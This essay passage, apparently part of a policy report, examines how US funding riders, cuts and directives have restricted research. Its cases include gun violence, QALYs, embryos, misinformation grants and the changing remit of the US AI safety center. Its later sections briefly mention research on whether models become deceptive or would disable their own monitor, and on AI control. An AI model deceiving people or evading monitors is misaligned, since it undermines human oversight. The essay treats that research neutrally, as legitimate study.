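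The best evidence on why the CDC withdrew from gun research is what its own officials told the GAO. Schwartz quotes their account from the GAO's 2017 report to Congress on firearm safety programs. The officials said they had always understood the rider to prohibit advocacy but permit data collection and scientific studies. They limited the research anyway because the agency had lost the equivalent of its gun research budget in 1997 and had learned that further cuts were possible if the research continued.

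On this account, the rider's vague wording mattered less than many descriptions suggest. *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*, for example, reports that the amendment did not prohibit research but that people interpreted it as doing so. If the CDC's officials described their reasoning accurately, they understood that research was still allowed but feared for the agency's next budget. But they were speaking two decades later, and few officials like to admit that their agency misread a law, so confusion can't be ruled out. Ladapo and colleagues report that the provision left both CDC officials and researchers uncertain about what they could study.

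NIH told the GAO that it did not consider the rider so limiting. The GAO found that NIH continued to support a broad range of research on preventing violence, including firearm safety, although the funding was unstable. Two agencies in the same department thus responded differently to the same wording. One likely reason is NIH's size. A committee that wanted to punish it for a few gun studies would have had to threaten a budget of tens of billions of dollars. Congress had also never taken away a sum equal to NIH's spending on gun research, and it applied the rider to NIH 15 years after the CDC. The comparison can't show how much each of these factors mattered, but it shows that the wording alone did not force an agency to stop.

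### How much research was missing

Stark and Shah (2017) tried to measure the gap in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death*. For each of the 30 leading causes of death in the United States from 2004 to 2014, they looked up the amount of federal research funding and the number of medical publications from 2004 to 2015. They found the publications in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical literature, and the grants in a federal database of funded projects.

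They then fitted a line relating the logarithm of funding to the logarithm of the death rate across the 30 causes, and did the same for publications. Each line predicts the funding or number of publications that a cause with a given death rate would typically attract. They compared the actual figures for each cause with these predictions.

| Gun violence, 2004 to 2015 | Predicted from deaths | Observed | Observed as a share of predicted |
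|---|---|---|---|
| Federal research funding | $1.4 billion | $22 million | 1.6% |
| Publications | 38,897 | 1,738 | 4.5% |

Relative to its death rate, gun violence had the fewest publications of the causes compared, and only falls had less funding. The $22 million is about $1.8 million a year. The CDC alone had reportedly spent $2.6 million in the year before the rider, when a dollar bought considerably more. The comparison is rough because the older figure is an agency total and the newer one comes from a search by subject, but it suggests that funding fell.

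Stark and Shah also noted that sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, killed about as many people as guns did but received well over a hundred times as much research money. The Trace (2017), a news site that covers gun violence, reports that this comparison angered critics. They had some reason to object, because doctors often record another illness as the underlying cause when a patient dies of sepsis, so death certificates probably understate its toll. But sepsis is only one of the 30 causes behind the fitted line, and correcting its death count would hardly close a gap of this size. Stark, who had earned NRA patches as a child and been on a riflery team at summer camp, told The Trace that he had no political agenda.

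The study is good evidence that the gap was large but weak evidence about its cause. All the data come from after 1996, so they can't show a change from before the amendment. Death rates are also only one reason to fund research. Drug companies and large patient groups support research on cancer and heart disease, but injuries have neither. Stark and Shah found that injuries in general received little money. Falls received even less relative to deaths than gun violence did, though no rider restricted research on them. But gun violence also had less funding and fewer publications than motor vehicle accidents and poisoning, so the general neglect of injuries can't explain the whole gap. MEDLINE misses much of criminology, which makes the publication gap look wider than it was. Stark and Shah argue that the true funding gap is probably wider than their figure, since guns kill many young people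 and injure far more people than they kill.

Comparisons over time give better evidence about cause. Ladapo and colleagues compared publications on firearms and young people with publications on other leading causes of death, before and after Congress acted. According to Stark and Shah's summary, gun publications grew less than expected between 1991 and 2010. *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* covers a longer period and finds a decline that began in the late 1990s or early 2000s and lasted about a decade. That timing is consistent with an effect of the amendment, because studies already under way in 1996 would have taken a few years to appear.

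But the decline occurred in all the disciplines the study covered, including the social and behavioural sciences, which presumably relied less on the CDC. The rider may also have deterred researchers it did not apply to, much as Kempner's interviewees avoided topics after seeing a colleague attacked. Gun homicides had also fallen steeply since 1993, and some researchers may have moved on to problems that were getting worse. Publication counts can't distinguish between these explanations. The officials' statements to the GAO are stronger evidence, at least for the CDC, because they give the reason for the decision as well as its date.

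### What the rider's defenders get right

Some of the people responsible for the research did sound like campaigners. Mark Rosenberg, who ran the injury center, told a Washington Post columnist in 1994 that he wanted Americans to change how they saw guns as they had with cigarettes, which had gone from glamorous to dirty, deadly and banned. A gun owner whose taxes paid for the center could reasonably have asked whether it would publish a result favourable to guns. *CDC Restores Study Acknowledging Self-Defense Gun Use Buried During Biden Era* (Hutchison, 2026), an article for the conservative Daily Caller, repeats a quotation from the period in which Deborah Prothrow-Stith, a Harvard public health professor, wrote that she hated guns and would ban all except those for sport.

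Prothrow-Stith was not a CDC official, and researchers with strong opinions can still do sound work. Rosenberg's remark is harder to dismiss. Congress could have responded by forbidding the center's staff to take any public position on gun laws, for or against, or by requiring outside review of every gun study's methods. Instead it moved the research money. A ban on advocacy does not require a smaller research budget, and the center could see from the two measures together that Congress considered its studies the problem. Dickey eventually changed his mind, and in 2012 he and Rosenberg, by then friends, called in the Washington Post for more research on gun violence.

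Hutchison's main story gives the defenders a more recent example. During the Biden administration, the CDC removed information about the use of guns in self-defence from its website. According to emails obtained by The Reload, a news site about guns, gun control groups had lobbied for the change with the support of Senator Richard Durbin, a Democrat. In August 2026, the CDC restored the material, which cites estimates of between 60,000 and 2.5 million defensive uses a year. Devin Hughes of GVPedia, a group that promotes gun violence research, called the restoration "politically motivated laundering of disinformation". The wide range shows that the true number is very uncertain, and a good summary would explain why the surveys disagree. If the lobbying was the real reason for the removal, it was distortion in favour of gun control. The rider did not prevent this, because it restricts only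 advocacy for gun control.

Defenders are also right that research never stopped completely. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, kept funding it. But this was only a partial substitute for CDC funding, according to *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* (2026), because criminal justice researchers mainly study deterrence and criminal investigation, while public health researchers look for ways to prevent shootings by changing the conditions that lead to them. About two-thirds of American gun deaths are suicides, according to Vice, and better criminal investigation does little to prevent those.

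Finally, defenders argue that the CDC censored itself, and by its own account it did. NIH's behaviour suggests that a bolder agency might have continued some of the work, and the CDC's leaders deserve part of the blame for giving up so much for so long. But they had lost the money once and had learned that they could lose more. Congress could have corrected them in any year's spending law by saying that it wanted the research to continue. It waited 22 years to say even that the research was allowed. Congress saw the CDC overreact to its threat and still renewed the threat every year, so it was presumably content with the result.

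### Permission first, money later

President Obama took the first step toward restoring the research in January 2013, a month after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. He signed a memorandum telling the CDC and the department's other science agencies to study the causes of gun violence and ways to prevent it, or to pay others to do so, as Schwartz recounts. The memorandum left little doubt that the administration considered the research lawful, although it applied only as far as existing law and available money allowed.

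NIH responded that year by using the word "firearm" in a funding announcement for the first time, according to *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations*, a study of how gun researchers train their successors. *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* reports three NIH studies explicitly about firearm injury in the period that followed, and nearly $2 million in Justice Department grants in 2014. The CDC largely stayed out of gun research. Congress refused Obama's request for an extra $10 million for CDC gun research in every budget from fiscal 2014 to fiscal 2017.

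This is about as close to an experiment as the history offers. The president removed most of the legal doubt but not the financial threat, and the CDC did not return to the field. The president's assurance did not change *p* in the earlier calculation, because the officials were worried about what Congress would do.

In March 2018, Congress kept the rider but addressed the doubt about it. The explanatory statement for that year's spending law noted that the health secretary had said the CDC had authority to study the causes of gun violence. This put on record that Congress knew of the secretary's reading and had not objected, which would have made it harder for a committee to punish the agency for acting on it. The statement did not define "promote" or provide money.

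Congress provided money for gun research in the fiscal 2020 budget. The House had passed a bill with $25 million each for the CDC and NIH, but the final law gave them $12.5 million each. President Trump signed it with the rider still in force. The agencies then made dozens of awards, mostly for two- or three-year projects. Officials no longer had to guess whether Congress would tolerate gun studies, because it had ordered them to fund some. The 2018 clarification may have made the appropriation easier to pass, but there is little sign that it alone revived the CDC's research.

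States and private donors had meanwhile filled part of the gap. California committed $5 million over five years to a firearm research center at the University of California, Davis, which opened in 2017. That was $1 million a year, less than half of what the CDC had spent on firearm research in 1996. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, put $20 million into a national research fund in 2018.

Federal funding is still modest by Stark and Shah's measure. They predicted $1.4 billion over 12 years, or about $117 million a year, and $25 million a year is roughly a fifth of that. Actual spending may be higher, since *Information Needs and Data Harmonization* reports that the CDC and NIH awarded more than $150 million for research on preventing firearm injuries between 2020 and 2022. Dedicated appropriations for those three years totaled only $75 million, so the larger figure must include other money,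 perhaps from NIH's general budget.

Some of the damage will take longer to repair. *Information Needs and Data Harmonization* describes the data on gun injuries as "disordered and highly segmented" after decades without steady funding, which limits researchers to narrow studies. Researchers are also scarce. In Holman and Bruner's model, the most productive researchers train most of the newcomers, and a field that goes without grants for 20 years has few such researchers left. *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations* examines whether more money will produce more gun researchers, and notes that some established investigators work alone, which limits how fast the field can grow. Federal agencies have begun to pay for training, but a student who started in 2020 would only recently have become able to supervise others.

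### The rider in 2026

The rider is still law. The spending act for fiscal 2026, which the president signed on 3 February 2026, again bars the health department from using its money, "in whole or in part, to advocate or promote gun control". Congress also kept funding the research, although both the president's request and the House bill had proposed nothing for the CDC's program. *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026), from COSSA, an association that lobbies for social science, reports $12.5 million each for the CDC and NIH. According to a partisan summary on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website, the House had also wanted riders that would have "banned gun research", but the final law left them out.

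In its report language, the same committee told the CDC to ensure that its awards "support ideologically and politically unbiased research projects". Unlike the rider, this instruction is neutrally worded and would apply equally to a study biased in favour of guns. Its effect will depend on who judges the bias. An official who expects the committee to see bias mainly in studies critical of guns has the same reasons for caution as officials had in 1997.

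Congress reconsiders this funding in every budget. COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) reports that the House Appropriations Committee advanced its bill for the next fiscal year on 9 June 2026. The committee's Democrats report that the bill would again eliminate the CDC's $12.5 million for firearm injury research. The uncertainty itself hinders research, because a three-year project cannot rely on a program that may disappear after one year.

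The CDC kept planning to award the money. In a forecast posted on 9 July 2026, it said it expected to make 12 awards of up to $650,000 each to test ways of preventing gun injuries, deaths and crime "without infringing on the rights of legal firearm owners" (CDC, 2026). A study of counselling for suicidal patients would clearly qualify. A licensing law restricts legal owners to some degree, so a researcher who wanted to find out whether one saves lives would have to guess whether the study qualified, and might decide that the application wasn't worth the months it would take to write.

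## Limits on purpose, method and subject, and cuts used as punishment

Congress aimed the 1996 gun rider at advocacy, but research suffered because officials avoided studies that might be seen as advocacy. Other restrictions apply to the research itself. Legislators have required studies to serve an approved purpose, forbidden a method of analysis, and denied money to a class of experiments. They have also cut or closed research bodies after unwelcome work, though it is often hard to prove that the work was the reason.

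### Purpose: political science in 2013

In March 2013, Congress passed a spending law with an amendment by Senator Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican. The amendment applied to the political science program of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities. The program could fund only projects that NSF's director certified as promoting national security or the country's economic interests. The program cost about $10 million a year, well under 1% of NSF's budget.

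Coburn said he wanted to stop waste. He argued that studies of presidential power, or of Americans' views on the filibuster (a way for a Senate minority to delay a vote), would not save lives or make the country more competitive. Many taxpayers would agree. But his examples included research on Congress, and a senator has an obvious stake in what the public learns about the Senate.

NSF asked reviewers of the proposals it already had to weigh the new condition alongside scientific merit. In August 2013, it cancelled the next of the program's two yearly calls for proposals, and political scientists blamed the amendment. The limit lapsed after about ten months, in January 2014, when Congress left it out of the spending law for fiscal 2014.

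As worded, the amendment passes the opposite-answer test, because a study of the filibuster would have struggled to get a certificate whatever it was likely to find. But the director had to certify a project before anyone knew the result, and it is easier to certify a study that promises to help the armed forces than one that may conclude a weapons program is useless, even though the second could do more for national security. The amendment also named only one program, so a sociologist with a similar proposal could easily avoid it by applying elsewhere in NSF.

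Some bills for the US center contain similar wording about purpose. It would bind the center, which has far fewer other sources of funding than a university department.

### Method: the price of a healthy year

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), a nonprofit that funds comparisons of medical treatments. The same law bars PCORI from using a standard tool of health economics as a test of value.

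That tool is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which combines the length and quality of life in one number. Analysts give each year a weight, usually between 0 for death and 1 for full health, and add the weights up. To compare a new treatment with an old one, they divide the extra cost by the extra QALYs:

cost per QALY = (*C*₁ − *C*₀) / (*Q*₁ − *Q*₀)

*C*₁ and *Q*₁ are the cost and the QALYs with the new treatment, and *C*₀ and *Q*₀ are the same figures for the old one. Suppose a new drug costs $60,000 more and gives patients two extra years at a weight of 0.75. That is 1.5 more QALYs at $40,000 each. The drug would be good value to a health system with a threshold of $50,000 per QALY, but not to one with a threshold of $30,000. England's health service has used such a threshold for many years.

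PCORI may not develop or use a dollars-per-QALY threshold, or a similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, to decide which care is cost-effective or recommended. It can still fund a trial testing whether one drug relieves pain better than another, but cannot then conclude that the better drug isn't worth its price by this standard, or that the same money would do more good for patients with a different disease. On a narrow reading of the ban, its researchers could calculate cost-per-QALY ratios and leave readers to apply their own thresholds. PCORI has been more cautious and does not fund cost-effectiveness studies.

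Disability groups had a serious argument for the ban. An operation that gives an otherwise healthy patient ten more years of life yields ten QALYs. If the patient has a permanent disability and analysts weight life with that disability at 0.5, the same operation yields five QALYs and costs twice as much per QALY. In 1992, the first Bush administration rejected Oregon's plan for rationing care to poor patients partly because the plan undervalued the lives of disabled people.

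The rival explanation is political. The law passed amid claims that it would set up "death panels", and makers of expensive treatments had a strong incentive to oppose comparisons of price with benefit. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, does not normally weigh cost when it decides what to cover. Without a judgment of a treatment's value, it will usually pay, so the ban helps costly treatments even though its wording is neutral. Both motives probably played a part. Congress could have met the disability objection more narrowly by requiring analysts to count every added year of life equally, regardless of disability.

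Other organizations still use the method. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a private nonprofit in Boston, publishes costs per QALY for new drugs, so Americans can still find the missing comparison for some treatments. But the ban is written into PCORI's authorization rather than an annual spending law, and it is still in force more than a decade after the Coburn amendment ended.

### Subject: research on embryos

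The Dickey–Wicker amendment, a rider on embryo research, is named after Jay Dickey, the sponsor of the gun rider, and Representative Roger Wicker of Mississippi. Congress first enacted it in January 1996 and has renewed it every year since. It bars the Department of Health and Human Services from paying for the creation of human embryos for research, or for "research in which" embryos are destroyed or knowingly put at risk beyond certain limits.

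Nobody had grown human embryonic stem cells when Congress wrote those words. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin did so in 1998, with private money. Removing the cells destroys the embryo, but the cells can multiply in the laboratory for years, and other scientists can study them without using another embryo. The rider left open whether the government could pay for that later work.

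In January 1999, Harriet Rabb, the department's general counsel, concluded that it could. She reasoned that stem cells are not embryos, because they cannot develop into a human being on their own. The government could therefore pay scientists to study the cells once they had been removed, but it could not pay anyone to remove them. President George W. Bush limited the funding in 2001 to cell lines that already existed, and President Obama lifted that restriction in 2009. Congress did not change the rider's wording either time.

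Two scientists who worked with adult stem cells, James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, then sued the government in *Sherley v. Sebelius*. They argued that the rider forbade the research and that Obama's policy gave them more competitors for grants. In August 2010, Judge Royce Lamberth provisionally agreed with their reading of the law. He treated the removal of the cells and the later experiments as parts of the same research, and ordered the government to stop funding it. His reasoning would also have ruled out the work Bush had allowed. NIH halted its own experiments and suspended its review of new grants until an appeals court let the funding resume 17 days later.

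In April 2011, the appeals court overturned the order by two votes to one. It found the word "research" ambiguous and the government's reading reasonable. It also noted that Congress had kept renewing the rider while knowing how officials interpreted it. The case ended in January 2013, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

Supporters of the rider see Rabb's opinion as a lawyer's trick, since the government was creating demand for cells obtained by destroying embryos. Her defenders reply that Congress had banned a particular act and could have banned research on the cells too. Either way, the objection is to how scientists get the cells. It applies whether or not the cells cure anything, so the rider is a moral limit and a poor example of distortion. Other funders also replaced much of the money. In 2004, California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research, far more than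 the state later gave its firearm research center.

The litigation showed that a field's funding can depend on who interprets a single phrase. The scientists' experiments had not changed when Lamberth issued his order. An agency would have less protection in such a case today, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous laws.

### Punishment: the back-pain guideline

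The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research was a small federal agency that studied which treatments worked and published guidelines for doctors. In December 1994, it issued a guideline on acute low back pain. A panel of outside experts had concluded that most patients recover within about a month without surgery and that few need an early operation.

Spine surgeons attacked the panel's methods. Some of their criticism was scientific, since the panel gave most weight to controlled trials and surgeons had run few. Researchers funded by the agency had already questioned the evidence for spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae together. A company that made screws for the operation sued to stop the guideline. Surgeons also formed a lobbying group that urged Congress to abolish the agency.

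House Republicans did propose abolishing the agency in 1995. It survived, but Congress cut its budget by roughly a fifth, from about $159 million in fiscal 1995 to $125 million in fiscal 1996. The agency soon stopped writing guidelines. From 1997, it paid research centers to review the evidence and left the recommendations to medical societies and insurers. In 1999, Congress renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, dropping "policy" from the title.

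The surgeons were not the only cause of the cut. Republicans had just won both houses of Congress for the first time in 40 years and were cutting domestic programs broadly. Many of them also associated the agency with President Clinton's failed health plan. It might well have lost money that year even without the back pain guideline. The best evidence that the guideline mattered is that the surgeons' group was formed over this dispute and lobbied for what the House then proposed. The agency's response also suggests that the guideline mattered. It could have dealt with losing a fifth of its money by writing fewer guidelines, but it stopped writing them altogether because they had drawn opposition.

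This looks much like the CDC's retreat from gun research, except that Congress added no rider. Doctors could still read the evidence in the reviews, but they no longer had a federal body telling them plainly when to avoid an operation. A court could not have helped, because no law entitled the agency to the previous year's budget.

### Closing the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give its members their own source of advice on science. The office published about 750 studies, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, decided which studies it undertook. The office cost about $22 million a year. Congress stopped funding it in 1995, and it closed that September.

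Many admirers of the Office of Technology Assessment blame its closure on its work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. In 1984, the office published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, who thought a near-perfect shield was too unlikely to be the basis of national policy. Supporters of the plan were furious. Some Republicans came to see the office as an ally of the Democrats, who had controlled the House since the office was founded.

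The timing counts against this explanation. Eleven years passed between the paper and the closure, and Republicans controlled the Senate for the first few of them without abolishing the office. The Republican majority that took over in 1995 had promised to shrink Congress's own staff, and closing an office with fewer than 200 employees was an easy saving to announce. Legislators also complained that its studies often took more than a year, too long to inform many votes. Newt Gingrich, the new speaker of the House, thought members could simply consult scientists themselves. Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican, led an effort to save the office.

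The case that Congress cut the funding as punishment is therefore weaker here than for the back-pain guideline. The office's reputation probably made it an easier target, but no particular finding clearly led to its closure. The effect on the public was broader, though, because Congress lost the office's advice on every subject. The Government Accountability Office began doing similar studies on a small scale in 2002 and set up a larger science team only in 2019. The 1972 law authorizing the closed office is still in force, and Congress could reopen it with an appropriation, but the authorization is of little use without money.

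### The misinformation grants NSF ended

On 18 April 2025, NSF announced that it would no longer support research aimed at combating "misinformation", "disinformation" or "malinformation" if it could be used to infringe Americans' freedom of speech. Malinformation is true information spread to do harm. NSF cited an executive order against federal censorship that President Trump had signed on his first day back in office. It began cancelling existing grants the same day, and within weeks it had ended more than a thousand, on misinformation, diversity and other subjects. NSF told researchers in form letters that their projects no longer matched its priorities.

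These cancellations limited both the subject and the purpose of research. They were also more disruptive than the Coburn amendment, which mostly delayed new awards. A team that loses its grant halfway through a survey of voters cannot interview them about the same election later.

The administration's supporters had been making their case for more than a year. In February 2024, a House subcommittee led by Representative Jim Jordan accused NSF of paying universities and companies to develop AI tools that would help social media platforms censor people. Some of the projects did build tools for fact-checkers or moderators. People can reasonably object to the government financing software that helps companies remove lawful speech, even if the software works perfectly.

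NSF could have met this objection by refusing to fund moderation tools while continuing to fund measurement. A study of whether warning labels change people's minds may find that the labels are useless or make matters worse, which critics of moderation would welcome, and cancelling the study protects nobody's speech. The criteria in the announcement also included how others might use a result, and critics of the administration are more likely to use a finding that a popular claim is false than a finding that fact-checkers are biased. This is a reason to suspect distortion, but proving it would require comparing the cancelled grants with similar ones that NSF allowed to continue.

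In June 2025, a federal judge in California ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore many of the grants they had cancelled at the University of California. Researchers elsewhere had to bring their own cases. A future president could also reverse the policy by signing an order, unless Congress made it law.

### The House bill for fiscal 2027

The House Appropriations Committee proposed something close to that in the spring of 2026, in its spending bill for commerce, justice and science. The bill would fund NSF and the Commerce Department, including NIST and the US center within it. The committee's summary, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, lists support for executive orders, including those on censorship and diversity, along with investment in AI and a ban on "classifying speech as misinformation".

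The listed orders would not become law just because a summary mentions them. The binding text is in the bill's general provisions, which apply to all the agencies it funds. In the draft that the House Appropriations Committee (2026) printed in April, none of these provisions mentions AI, but several would affect AI research.

| Section | What it would forbid | AI research it could reach |
|---|---|---|
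| 526 | Bilateral work with China by NASA or the White House science office, with narrow exceptions | Joint safety research arranged by that office; NIST is not covered |
| 550 | Carrying out a 2022 White House memorandum on free, immediate access to federally funded papers | How soon the public can read results, whatever they are |
| 551 | Spending on diversity, equity and inclusion programs, offices or policies | Possibly tests of whether a model treats groups of people differently |
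| 554 | Processing grant applications from anyone who informs federal employees about diversity or implicit bias | Any project by such an applicant, even an unrelated one |
| 573 | Classifying Americans' communications as misinformation, or funding groups that urge companies to censor lawful speech | Collections of false posts, software that detects them, and perhaps tests of chatbots |

Section 573 would matter most. Its wording is the same in H.R. 8845, the version the committee sent to the full U.S. House on 15 May. The section's first part forbids agencies to "classify or facilitate the classification of" any communication by a United States person as misinformation, disinformation or malinformation. A computer scientist who wants to test whether an AI model can recognize false claims needs examples already labelled true or false. If the examples are real posts by Americans, an NSF grant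 for labelling them would break the rule. The scientist could use invented or foreign posts, but the test would then be a weaker measure of how the model performs on American social media.

Chatbots raise a harder problem. The section does not define "United States person", but another section of the same bill uses the definition in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which includes companies incorporated in the United States. If a court applied that definition here and decided that a chatbot's answers are its maker's communications, the US center could not label an American model's false statements about an election as misinformation, though it could still label a Chinese model's that way. That would fail the opposite-answer test, because the public would see reports only of foreign falsehoods. A court might well reject this reading, but a cautious official would have to consider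 it before approving a study. The word "facilitate" is also at least as vague as "promote" was in the gun rider.

The second part of the section forbids agencies to "partner with or fund" organizations that recommend censoring Americans' lawful speech. A university is an organization, so under a literal reading, an AI laboratory could lose its grant because an unrelated institute on the same campus advised a platform to remove faked videos of candidates. Section 554 is similarly broad. A researcher who had explained to federal staff how a hiring algorithm can reproduce implicit bias might be unable to get an application considered, even for work on protecting models from theft.

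Congress could exempt research and still stop officials from labelling citizens' opinions, which supporters can fairly say is not the government's business. It eventually made a similar exemption clear for research on guns. Section 501 of the bill offers a neutral model, since it forbids unauthorized spending on "publicity or propaganda" whichever side it favours.

Most AI safety research would fall outside these provisions. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon, break into a computer or disable its own monitor doesn't involve classifying anyone's speech. Section 505 would also give the US center a little protection. It requires agencies to notify the appropriations committees 30 days before using money to eliminate a program or to reorganize or rename an office. The committees would have no formal veto, but officials could not lawfully close the center without warning.

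The size of the budget would probably affect a team working on dangerous capabilities more than any of the riders would. The bill would give NIST $1.3 billion, almost 30% less than in fiscal 2026. About $275 million of the $1 billion in its main research account would go to local projects chosen by members of Congress, leaving around $725 million. Nothing in the bill ties the cut to a finding NIST published, and the president had asked for a much deeper cut, so this looks like an ordinary, if severe, choice of priorities.

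The committee's report language resembles a milder form of the Coburn amendment. As COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026) shows, the committee "directs" NSF to prioritize research that serves national security, including work "to advance AI and quantum computing", but only "encourages" it to support research on AI's effects on society. This language would not exclude any subject, but it would apply to a $7 billion agency, whereas Coburn's amendment applied to a $10 million program. An NSF official who could fund only one more project could reasonably infer that the committee would prefer work on improving AI models to a study of how they affect their users.

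The report language also directs NSF to pause new policies on public access to research papers. COSSA quotes the committee as noting that the statement accompanying the fiscal 2026 law had already instructed the White House science office to repeal the 2022 memorandum. Congress can therefore achieve much of what section 550 proposes without passing it.

### Still only a bill

None of these provisions had become law as part of a fiscal 2027 act by early December 2026, although some, such as the limit on work with China, repeat restrictions from earlier years. The House Appropriations Committee approved the bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). Congress then passed a stopgap law that keeps agencies running until 11 December. Both chambers still had work to do on the annual bills,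 and Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, expected another stopgap lasting into February or March (Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Senate leaders began preparing a stopgap on 3 December, according to Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*.

Delay probably hurts the House riders' chances, since Democrats are due to take control of the House in January. The Senate's mid-November draft is also more favorable to research. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, a comparison by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, puts the Senate figure for NSF at about $8.83 billion, slightly above the fiscal 2026 level. The president had asked for $3.96 billion and proposed closing NSF's directorate for the social sciences, which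 had housed the program Coburn restricted. The House bill does not address the closure, while the report accompanying the Senate draft rejects it.

One restriction in the stopgap favours researchers. Smith (2026), in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, reports that senators added a provision that prevents the White House budget office from putting a proposed rule on grants into effect while the stopgap lasts. The rule, proposed in May 2026, would change how agencies across the government award grants, and critics fear it would let politics override scientific merit. The Senate's draft full-year bills would not block the rule, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation, though they would make it harder for the office to reduce what universities can charge for overheads. Unless Congress renews the provision, it will expire with the stopgap on 11 December.

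## What government AI institutes have been told to study

Congress wrote the riders on gun and embryo research into law, but the executive branch chooses what the US center studies. Officials have rewritten the instructions for the center, or for the outside researchers who work with it, four times since 2023.

### The center's instructions, 2023 to 2026

In August 2024, NIST described the founding task as advancing "the science of AI safety" and addressing the risks of advanced AI systems. Staff were to find out whether models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon, and whether models might become deceptive. NIST also set up a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and other organizations to help develop guidelines and standards. According to The National, its original purpose was to support "safe and trustworthy AI".

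In March 2025, two months into President Trump's second term, WIRED reported that NIST had revised its agreement with consortium partners. According to the article, reprinted by EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". NIST also dropped work on labelling AI-generated content and tracing where content came from. It asked one group to develop testing tools "to expand America's global AI position".

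One researcher at a member organization, who spoke to WIRED anonymously for fear of reprisal, predicted that AI would become unfair and unsafe. Stella Biderman, who runs the nonprofit EleutherAI, was less surprised and thought the rewriting "was necessary to continue to exist".

Fairness and ideological bias are different subjects. Fairness researchers usually study whether a system treats people differently because of their race, sex or income, for example when it ranks job applicants. Ideological bias concerns the political views a model favours, whether left-wing or right-wing. WIRED mentions a 2021 study which found that Twitter's algorithm was more likely to show users right-leaning views. If NIST would have welcomed a similar finding about a chatbot as readily as a finding of left-wing bias, it only replaced one legitimate subject with another. The agreement doesn't make clear whether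 NIST would have, and the consortium published too little afterwards to show how members interpreted the wording.

Five days before the AI Safety Institute was renamed in June 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the planned name kept the word "safety" and that an early draft of the press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. The Department of Commerce's final statement still listed cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, as examples of "demonstrable risks". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick added the tasks of comparing American and "adversary" AI systems and searching the adversaries' systems for security flaws and "malign foreign influence".

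Lutnick also told the center to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This is diplomacy rather than research, and it gives the testers a stake in their results. A center that has to persuade other governments not to regulate American models will find it awkward to publish evidence that one of them is dangerous.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House gave the center much more research to do. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the text. The best-known instructions are political. The White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its risk management framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework never specifically mentioned misinformation.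 The White House also told the center to study Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publish the results "as appropriate".

The same plan includes work that AI safety researchers had wanted for years. It has the center join a program led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (explaining why a model produces a given output), control systems, and resistance to attacks. It also has the center test American frontier models for national security risks, on the reasoning that these are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will have. A team that wanted to test whether a model would disable its own monitor could justify the study better by citing the plan's passage on control than by citing Lutnick's list.

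In May 2026, NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and said the members would concentrate on "AI measurement, innovation and adoption". FedScoop described this as part of a continuing trend away from safety. But one of the six new task groups will look for ways to reduce misinformation and leaks of sensitive information, so that intelligence analysts can rely on language models. NIST also restarted a group on chemical and biological security. In July, NIST told members in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that much of the earlier work would continue and that activity should resume "in earnest" in August. When members describe the consortium publicly, they must use a set text about "innovative and secure" AI.

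| Topic | Founding, 2023–24 | Consortium, March 2025 | Center, June 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 | Consortium, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | No change reported | Kept | Kept | Group restarted |
| Cyberattacks and model security | Included | No change reported | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Deceptive or uncontrolled models | Included | No change reported | Only covert behaviour in adversaries' models | Research on control and interpretability | Not named |
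| Fairness | Included | Dropped | Not named | Diversity references to be cut | "Bias effects" in one group's title |
| Misinformation and AI-made content | Included | Labelling and tracing dropped | Not named | References to be cut, but deepfake tests for courts encouraged | Returned, for intelligence analysis |
| Ideological bias | Not named | Added | Not named | Party talking points in Chinese models | Not named |
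| Foreign models | Not singled out | Not named | Added | Expanded | Not named |

Weapons and cybersecurity came through every revision. Fairness fared worst, and misinformation came back only once it had a use in national security.

### Britain drops bias, Europe and Japan keep it

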